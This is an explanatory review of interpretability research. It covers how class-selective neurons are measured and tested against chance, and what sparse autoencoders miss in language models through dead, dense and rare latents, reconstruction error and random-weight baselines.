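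This is strong evidence that image classifiers do not need highly class-selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity matters early in training, a period that the earlier studies mostly did not examine separately. A finished network might therefore depend little on selective units that helped it learn. The results also come from image classifiers, so they do not establish how much neurons with clear meanings matter in language models. They do show that we cannot assume a neuron matters just because people can easily describe it.

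### How the measure changes the verdict

Researchers have also disagreed about which units are selective. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compared several measures of selectivity on AlexNet, an image classifier, and on other convolutional networks, partly because earlier studies had conflicted. One group had described many highly selective units as object detectors with an important role in recognising objects, while Morcos and colleagues, using a different measure, had found that selective units were no more important than others.

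A unit can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a network sorts a million images into 1,000 equal classes. One unit activates on 100 of the 1,000 goldfinch images and on one in 1,000 of the other images. Every activation on a goldfinch image is slightly stronger than any on the other images.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Selectivity index | 0.98 |
| Goldfinches among the 100 most activating images | 100% |
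| Goldfinch images that activate the unit | 10% |
| Goldfinches among all the images that activate the unit | 9% |

This neuron is an almost perfect goldfinch detector by the first two measures, but the last two show that it misses 90% of goldfinches and that most of the images that activate it show something else. The selectivity index is high because it compares class averages, and the average for the other classes is very low. The index does not adjust for the fact that those classes contain 999 times as many images.

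The choice of measure therefore affects how to interpret the ablation results. If some high-index units are poor detectors, we learn little about good detectors from finding that those units are unimportant. Morcos and colleagues partly answer this objection by obtaining similar results with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about an image's class. But a unit can carry a lot of information about several classes without reliably detecting any one of them, so mutual information does not isolate good detectors either.

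Very rare activations inflate the selectivity index just as they inflate lifetime sparseness, so a unit that activates on a single image has an index of 1. For a dead unit, the index is zero divided by zero. Morcos and colleagues set it to 0, and Leavitt and Morcos got the same result by adding a tiny number to the denominator. Dead units therefore lower a network's average index, whereas silent neurons are left out of an average of lifetime sparseness. Two researchers could report different average selectivity for the same network only because they treated dead units differently.

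### Existence claims and prevalence claims

In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of over 300 works on interpreting neural networks, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) call cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". They argue that many papers show a method's greatest successes, often on toy models, and that readers may then overestimate how well the method works in general. They also worry that if a method earns attention by explaining a few simple neurons, researchers have less reason to develop ones that could explain complicated parts of a network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) similarly warns that cherry-picked results are not enough to show that anyone understands a neuron, and that the field still has no unified way to evaluate its findings.

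Case studies are usually defended as proof that something exists, not as a measure of how common it is. A researcher needs only one good example to show that a language model can contain a neuron with a single clear meaning, so it makes sense to look for the best one. Räuker and colleagues accept that individual examples can be useful illustrations. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) states that it presents some of the cleanest examples found in language models, in the hope of encouraging the view that ambitious interpretability is possible. Clean examples can support that view, but they cannot show what share of neurons are like them.

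Räuker and colleagues recommend that researchers also test their methods on neurons chosen at random, or chosen to be difficult, and say explicitly if a method works only in limited cases. Random sampling is the right way to estimate how common something is, but a poor way to find something rare. If one neuron in 300 has a high-scoring explanation, as in GPT-2 XL, a random sample of 100 neurons has a 72% chance of containing none, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that none exist. Researchers can avoid most of the problem by reporting both a random sample and a deliberate search, along with the number of neurons searched.

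The defence also works only if the example is genuine. In a network with thousands of neurons and dozens of possible concepts, some neuron will appear to match some concept by chance. The song neuron in BERT would also have seemed to prove that such neurons exist, but the match did not hold when Bolukbasi and colleagues tried other text.

### Testing single neurons against chance

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) tested whether the best matches between neurons and concepts in a network were better than chance would produce. The network was TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, and the data were records from a hospital emergency department. The concepts were diagnostic codes, such as those for transport accidents or congenital malformations. The model had 12 layers of 192 neurons, or 2,304 in all, and made four kinds of prediction, including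 whether a patient would need intensive care within 12 hours.

For each concept, they ranked the neurons by how much information their activations carried about it. They then gave each neuron–concept pair a "surprisal", which is higher the fewer neurons carry at least as much information:

surprisal = −log(share of neurons that carry at least as much information about the concept)

A neuron's selectivity for a concept is its surprisal for that concept divided by the sum of its surprisals for all concepts. If a neuron ranks highly for one concept and near the bottom for all the others, its selectivity for that concept is close to 1.

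The null hypothesis was that no neuron had a special association with any concept. If there are C concepts, the chance that a given pair has a selectivity of at least s is then

(1 − s)^(C − 1)

With 20 concepts, for example, the probability that a given neuron–concept pair reaches a selectivity of 0.4 by chance is about 0.00006. But the search would cover 46,080 pairs, so about three would reach 0.4 by chance. Knauer and Rodner correct for this by multiplying each probability by the number of pairs, then by two because they test both surprisal and selectivity.

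They applied the test to the pair with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity in each prediction task.

| Prediction | Concept | Surprisal | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care within 12 hours | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
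| Critical outcome | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four pairs were significant. The neuron in the bottom row carried more information about transport accidents than any other neuron in the model, but its result was not significant. Some neuron has to rank first for each concept, even in a network with no meaningful neurons, so ranking first is not evidence by itself. After the correction, surprisal alone can never be significant in this test, so the result depends entirely on selectivity.

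Most neurons in TabPFN were neither especially informative about a diagnosis nor selective for one. Knauer and Rodner conclude that some interpretable neurons exist but none is a grandmother cell, since even the best had a selectivity of only 0.73. Selectivity also tends to be higher when researchers test fewer concepts, and it doesn't account for concepts they leave out. Tests of a concept cell with 100 pictures have the same limitation.

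The p-values depend on assumptions that may not hold. The test treats neurons and concepts as independent, although neurons in one layer share inputs and many diagnoses occur together. Scarce data for a diagnosis could also make the scores less reliable than the theory assumes. The result with a p-value of 0.000002 could remain significant despite some error of this kind, but the result with a p-value of 0.006 has a much smaller margin.

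Other tests define chance differently. In the BERT study, people saw patterns for BERT's neurons clearly more often than in randomly chosen sentences, but no more often than for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Knauer and Rodner's null hypothesis is closer to the random-sentence baseline, because it concerns whether a neuron is associated with a concept at all. The two significant TabPFN neurons might therefore be no more selective than the best of many random mixtures.

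## Features learned by sparse autoencoders and what they leave out

Because few artificial neurons have a clear meaning, many interpretability researchers now describe the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead. They train the autoencoder on a model's activations, hoping each latent will have a single meaning. Unlike a neuron, which exists whether or not anyone describes it, a latent exists only if training produces it. A report on latents can therefore leave out things the autoencoder never learned, as well as things the researchers chose not to show.

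### How training works

The method assumes that a language model represents more features than it has neurons, an idea known as the superposition hypothesis. Each feature has its own direction in the space of possible activations, rather than its own neuron. The list x of activation values at one point in the model for one token is roughly a sum of a few of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

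Researchers use the autoencoder to estimate the directions. Its first half, the encoder, turns x into a list of latent activations, z. Its second half, the decoder, turns z back into an estimate of x:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights (W) and the constants (b). The function f sets negative values to zero, so each latent is either zero (inactive) or positive (active). Each latent has its own column in W_dec, the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it is active.

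In the original design, training reduces the following quantity, averaged over many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the latent activations)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is a penalty that keeps most latents inactive, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with more latents than x has values could copy x perfectly using meaningless latents. Newer designs limit activity in other ways. TopK keeps only the k most active latents for each token, BatchTopK applies a similar limit across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a minimum activation for each latent. The language model stays frozen while the autoencoder trains (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

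Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used autoencoders of typical sizes in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. At the layer they studied in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, x has 2,304 values. Their autoencoders had 32 times as many latents (73,728), with 80 to 320 of them active on an average token. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation.

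### Dead latents

Some latents, called dead latents, stop activating during training and never start again. A latent at zero adds nothing to the reconstruction, and a small change to its encoder weights usually leaves it at zero. Training makes small changes that reduce the loss, so it usually leaves the latent unchanged. A latent can die because an early update pushed its constant too low, or because other latents are always more active and fill the k places. Developers can reset a dead latent to represent a direction that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. They can also add a term to the loss that trains dead latents to predict the remaining error.

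In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. The largest had 34 million latents, but *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that many were dead, leaving well under 34 million usable features. *Mono Semanticity in Claude 3 Sonnet*, a reader's summary of the paper, reports that "dead" meant inactive on ten million tokens and that larger autoencoders had a higher share of dead latents.

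Some of that increase is unsurprising. According to the same summary, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. If activations were spread evenly, each latent in the autoencoder with 34 million latents would activate fewer than 90 times in ten million tokens, compared with up to 3,000 times in an autoencoder with one million. Activations are not spread evenly, so many latents in the largest autoencoder could easily have never activated in that many tokens. The dead group may therefore include some working latents for very rare features.

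A truly dead latent is an unused part of the autoencoder, and deleting it would not change any reconstruction. It provides no evidence about silent parts of the language model. If researchers retrained the autoencoder from different random starting values, different latents would probably die, even though the language model had not changed. The dead neurons in OPT, by contrast, are part of the language model itself.

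Leaving dead latents out of an average therefore does not bias it the way leaving out silent neurons does. If 80% of an autoencoder's working latents have a clear meaning, counting the dead ones would lower the percentage without revealing anything about the model. Dead latents matter because they leave the autoencoder less room for features, so it learns fewer of them.

### Features too rare to learn

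Rare features are the most likely to go unlearned, because they contribute little to the average error. Suppose two features are equally strong, but one is present on one token in 1,000 and the other on one in a million. Learning the common feature reduces the average squared error 1,000 times as much. Once the autoencoder has learned the common feature, splitting it into two more precise latents might remove a further 1% of the error it originally caused. That would still reduce the average error ten times as much as learning the rare feature.

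*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites work showing that larger autoencoders learn both new features and finer versions of old ones. Templeton and colleagues also found that how often a chemical element, city, animal or food occurs predicts whether an autoencoder learns a feature for it.

Nobody has a complete list of a real language model's features to check an autoencoder against. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four autoencoder designs, each with exactly 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity.

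In the more realistic version, the rarest features appeared in about one in 316,000 inputs and the most common in one in 16. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK found 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka found only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most frequent.

The frequencies of the features help explain why the reconstruction could be so much better than the recovery of features. In this version, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. An autoencoder could therefore miss more than half of the features and still capture nearly all the activity on a typical input. Similarly, a small group of neurons fires most of the spikes in the cortex and so dominates measurements of total activity.

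Rarity was not the only reason features were missed. When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only three. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka still explained about 67% of the variance, so they must have rebuilt the activations mainly from directions that did not match the true features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on the number of active latents per input leaves less room for such alternatives.

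This test may be harder than the real problem. It had 20% as many active features as dimensions, whereas the autoencoders for Gemma used between 3% and 14% as many active latents as dimensions. Real features may also be arranged in a more orderly way than random directions. The experiment is strong evidence that good reconstruction does not guarantee good recovery, but 7 to 9% is not an estimate of how many of Gemma's features researchers have found.

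One possible remedy is to look for rare features in text about their subject, where they are more common. A feature present on one token in a million in general text might be present on one in a thousand there. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised autoencoders for rare concepts and calls those concepts "dark matter". This is closer to the phrase's meaning in neuroscience than to its use by Engels and colleagues, who apply it to the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

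### Dense latents

Other latents activate so often that they seem to have no particular meaning. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a latent dense if it activates on more than 10% of tokens. It was unclear whether such latents came from the autoencoder's training procedure or from the language model. A researcher who assumed they came from the training procedure would leave them out of a report.

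To find out, Sun and colleagues took an autoencoder for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions covered by its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. If training created dense latents regardless of the data, the new autoencoder should have had them too, but it had almost none. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents still appeared. Training for longer did not get rid of dense latents either.

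This shows that dense latents reflect something in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Sun and colleagues therefore investigated what particular latents do. Some tracked the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others raised or lowered the probability of words with the same first letter. One of these was active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with R. Such signals have to be dense, since every token has a position and every next word has a first letter.

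Many dense latents came in pairs with almost exactly opposite directions. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative. A researcher who counts the latents in each pair separately could report up to twice as many dense signals as there are.

The most unusual group seemed to change meaning from one text to another. In one text, a pair of latents distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer; in another, it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one latent in each pair and asked a second language model which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. For 11 pairs, the answer was unclear 2 to 5% of the time when the examples came from the same text, but 53 to 80% of the time when they came from other texts.

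The intervention worked best on these pairs, so they are evidence that such latents may exist but not that they are common. Such latents would be easy to overlook because their top-activating examples come from many texts with no common theme. An automated explanation of one would probably score badly, and a researcher who reported only the best-explained latents would exclude it.

Other dense latents remain difficult to interpret. In the late layer, about 0.4% of latents lay close to directions that barely affect which token the model predicts next. Removing some of these latents changed the model's uncertainty about its prediction, but removing others had a negligible effect. Sun and colleagues speculate that those with a negligible effect track other internal signals.

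Their figures also imply that dense latents were few but very active. Three-quarters of that 0.4% were dense, and these made up 40% of all dense latents. Dense latents were therefore less than 1% of the total, or about 120 if the autoencoder had 16,384 latents. Since each was active on at least a tenth of tokens, an average token would have at least 12 of them active.

### The part that the autoencoder cannot rebuild

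Even a large autoencoder with few dead latents leaves part of each activation unexplained. Engels and colleagues studied this remainder in the language models Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations. They took the error, x − x̂, for each token and tested how much of it they could predict with a linear formula, where each predicted value is a weighted sum of the values in x.

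The researchers could predict between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. Reconstructions that were too short could explain only part of this. Those for Gemma were about 10% too short, but if that were the whole explanation, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the original activation x. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction. The researchers concluded that the autoencoders were mostly failing to learn some large groups of directions.

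Engels and colleagues call the predictable part of an autoencoder's error "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error". They compared autoencoders of different sizes with about the same number of active latents. In the middle layers, linear error shrank as the autoencoders grew, while nonlinear error stayed roughly constant.

This comparison let them divide the unexplained variance into three parts. To illustrate their method with invented numbers, suppose a small autoencoder leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, with 15 points of linear error and 15 of nonlinear error. A larger one leaves 24%, but 15 points are still nonlinear. If the total appears to level off at 20% for very large autoencoders, then the small one's 30% consists of 10 points from features it has not yet learned, 5 points of linear error that would remain at any size, and 15 points of nonlinear error.

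The division assumes that the trend continues beyond the largest autoencoder tested. It also fits the middle layers better than the others, where nonlinear error seemed to fall slightly as autoencoders got larger.

To check whether the two kinds of error differ, the researchers trained a new autoencoder on each. The one trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error left 59%. The second autoencoder's latents were also about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small but in the direction we would expect if nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features. A more powerful encoder reduced the total error by 3 to 5% and left nonlinear error almost unchanged.

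The unexplained part, including the nonlinear error, also affects the model's output. Adding either kind of error back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the amount added. An earlier study found that autoencoder errors disrupted the model more than random changes of the same size, which suggested that they were unusually damaging. Two later studies cited by Engels and colleagues compared the errors with more realistic changes, based on the difference between two real activations, and found no such effect.

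This error also affects circuit tracing, in which a researcher diagrams which features influence which others on a particular prompt. According to Engels and colleagues, such analysis relies on large noise terms to represent what the autoencoders did not reconstruct, which makes the diagrams harder to interpret. They could predict up to about 10% of an autoencoder's error from the features of earlier components, so most of the error remained. A diagram can therefore omit part of the computation even if it is right about every feature it includes.

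Larger autoencoders may not be enough to close the gap, because they tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a separate channel for dense signals. Such a channel would fit the results for dense latents, which also indicate that some of what a model represents is not sparse.

### Showcased features and random samples

The best-known features have clear, specific meanings. Templeton and colleagues found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, among others, in a much smaller, one-layer model. These examples, like the cleanest neurons, cannot show how common such features are.

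In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues list four kinds of evidence: detailed studies of a few features, human ratings of a large random sample, automated explanations of when every feature activates, and automated explanations of how every feature affects the output. They also report features that are effectively invisible when researchers examine one neuron at a time, so the autoencoder recovered some of what studies of individual neurons miss.

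Random samples can also reveal less impressive features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that a significant proportion of latents activate on only one token or a few different ones. A latent that detects the word "school" is easy to explain, but we learn much less about a model from it than from a latent that detects an abstract idea. Two autoencoders could have the same average explanation score even if most latents in one detected particular words and most in the other detected abstract ideas.

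A random sample of latents can also misrepresent the model's activity, because a latent that activates once in a million tokens is as likely to be chosen as one that activates on a third of them. If 0.75% of latents are dense, as the figures for Gemma suggest, a random sample of 100 has a 47% chance of containing none. Yet at least 12 dense latents would be active on an average token. A researcher could avoid this by also sampling latents in proportion to how often they activate.

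No sample of latents can include features that the autoencoder failed to learn. In the artificial data with realistic frequencies, a researcher could have rated every latent in the BatchTopK autoencoder and still have had no evidence of over 90% of the true features. Random sampling removes the bias in which latents researchers choose to show, but not the bias in which features the autoencoder learns. Electrode recordings have the same limitation, since a random sample of recorded units still excludes the silent cells.

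### Controls with random weights

If clear features show what a language model has learned, a model that has learned nothing should have fewer of them. Heap and colleagues tested this with Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on versions with random weights. As a further control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so a repeated word produced a different input each time.

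A language model wrote explanations for 100 randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder at each layer. A language model then used each explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones where the latent was active. In the largest Pythia model, the scores on this test overlapped for trained and random weights, while those for the noise control were close to chance.

Heap and colleagues found that the features themselves differed when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from the early layers to the later ones, which suggests that the features became more abstract. In the random models, the spread was usually lower and did not grow this way, so many of their latents probably detected one or a few tokens.

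A random network can have clear features because its input has structure. The word "school" is rare in text, and if it always enters the network as the same list of numbers, it may still have a recognisable direction after several random layers. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder trained on such a network may describe it correctly. If so, the high scores are accurate, but they are evidence about the text and the network's design, not about what the network learned.

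The result does not hold for every model. Bricken and colleagues found that explanation scores did separate trained from random weights in their one-layer model. Heap and colleagues found a clearer gap in the smaller Pythia models, which narrowed as the models grew. They also cite work on models trained on chess games, where autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, does not correspond to any single token, so a token detector would be of little help there.

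Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and made part of the autoencoder random instead. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and in another, the encoder weights did. In a third, the decoder directions could move at most about 37 degrees from where they started.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
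| Explanation score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding latents that match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The small differences are weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than they first appear, because partly random autoencoders can still learn a good deal. If only the decoder is random, training still determines when each latent activates, and an explanation score depends only on that. A direction that has moved 37 degrees has up to 36% of its squared length in learned directions. When the encoder weights are random, training cannot change the direction that activates each latent, only the threshold. But in BERT, too, random directions had top-activating examples that looked as coherent as those of real neurons.

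The comparison is still a serious problem for the measures. If they reliably detected whether an autoencoder had found the model's true features, fixing half of its weights at random values should have lowered the scores much more. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Position*, a paper on causal evidence in interpretability. A good explanation can predict when a latent will activate on new text without showing that the latent has the causal role its name suggests. Good reconstruction also does not show that the set of features is the only one that would fit.

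Trained autoencoders may still have learned something. Korznikov and colleagues offer their partly random versions as a baseline for future work. An explanation score of 0.90 means much more if the baseline scores 0.50 than if it scores 0.87.

### A small share of activity with a large effect

Explained variance weights every part of an activation equally, whatever the model uses it for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper published in July 2026, shows how misleading this can be. The researchers looked for activity that a model could put into words. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated the direction in the activations that would make the model more likely to produce that token now or later, on average over 1,000 prompts. The J-space is their name for the activity that a few of these directions, typically no more than 25,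 can together account for.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space accounted for at most 10% of activation variance. Only a small fraction of autoencoder features aligned with it, and most of the others concerned grammar and similar low-level matters.

The researchers then tested how much this small share mattered. They split the model's representation of a concept, such as a particular sport, into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part typically carried only 6 to 7% of the variance. They asked the model to think of a sport or some other item, then replaced one part of its choice's representation with the same part of another item's. The new item became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they replaced only the inside part, compared with 5% when they replaced only the outside part.

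The researchers scaled both parts to the same length in this experiment. The outside part is naturally almost four times as long, so it could have more influence in normal use. But when they inserted a concept into the model's activations and asked the model what it noticed, the outside part led to few correct reports even at several times the strength.

Removing the strongest J-space directions had similarly uneven effects. With the heaviest removal, accuracy on questions that required two-step reasoning fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find an answer in a passage about as well as before. A report that ignored the J-space because of its small variance would therefore miss something essential to reasoning, though much of what the model needs for ordinary tasks lies outside that space.

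The J-space is a selected sample because the researchers defined it by what the model can easily say. Their method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the model's layers are mostly uninterpretable. They describe the method as imperfect and say it captures the underlying structure incompletely. In one test, they replaced one concept with another, such as France with China, and checked whether the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent changed to match. Across all the concepts they tried, this worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the change.

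The fully trained autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested on Gemma left about 15% of the variance unexplained, which is more than the entire J-space accounts for in Claude. So an autoencoder with a good reconstruction score could, in principle, miss all the activity that a model relies on for multi-step reasoning. The Anthropic results suggest that autoencoders do capture some of it. In some layers, the features most closely aligned with the J-space affected the next part of the network more strongly than the J-space directions themselves.
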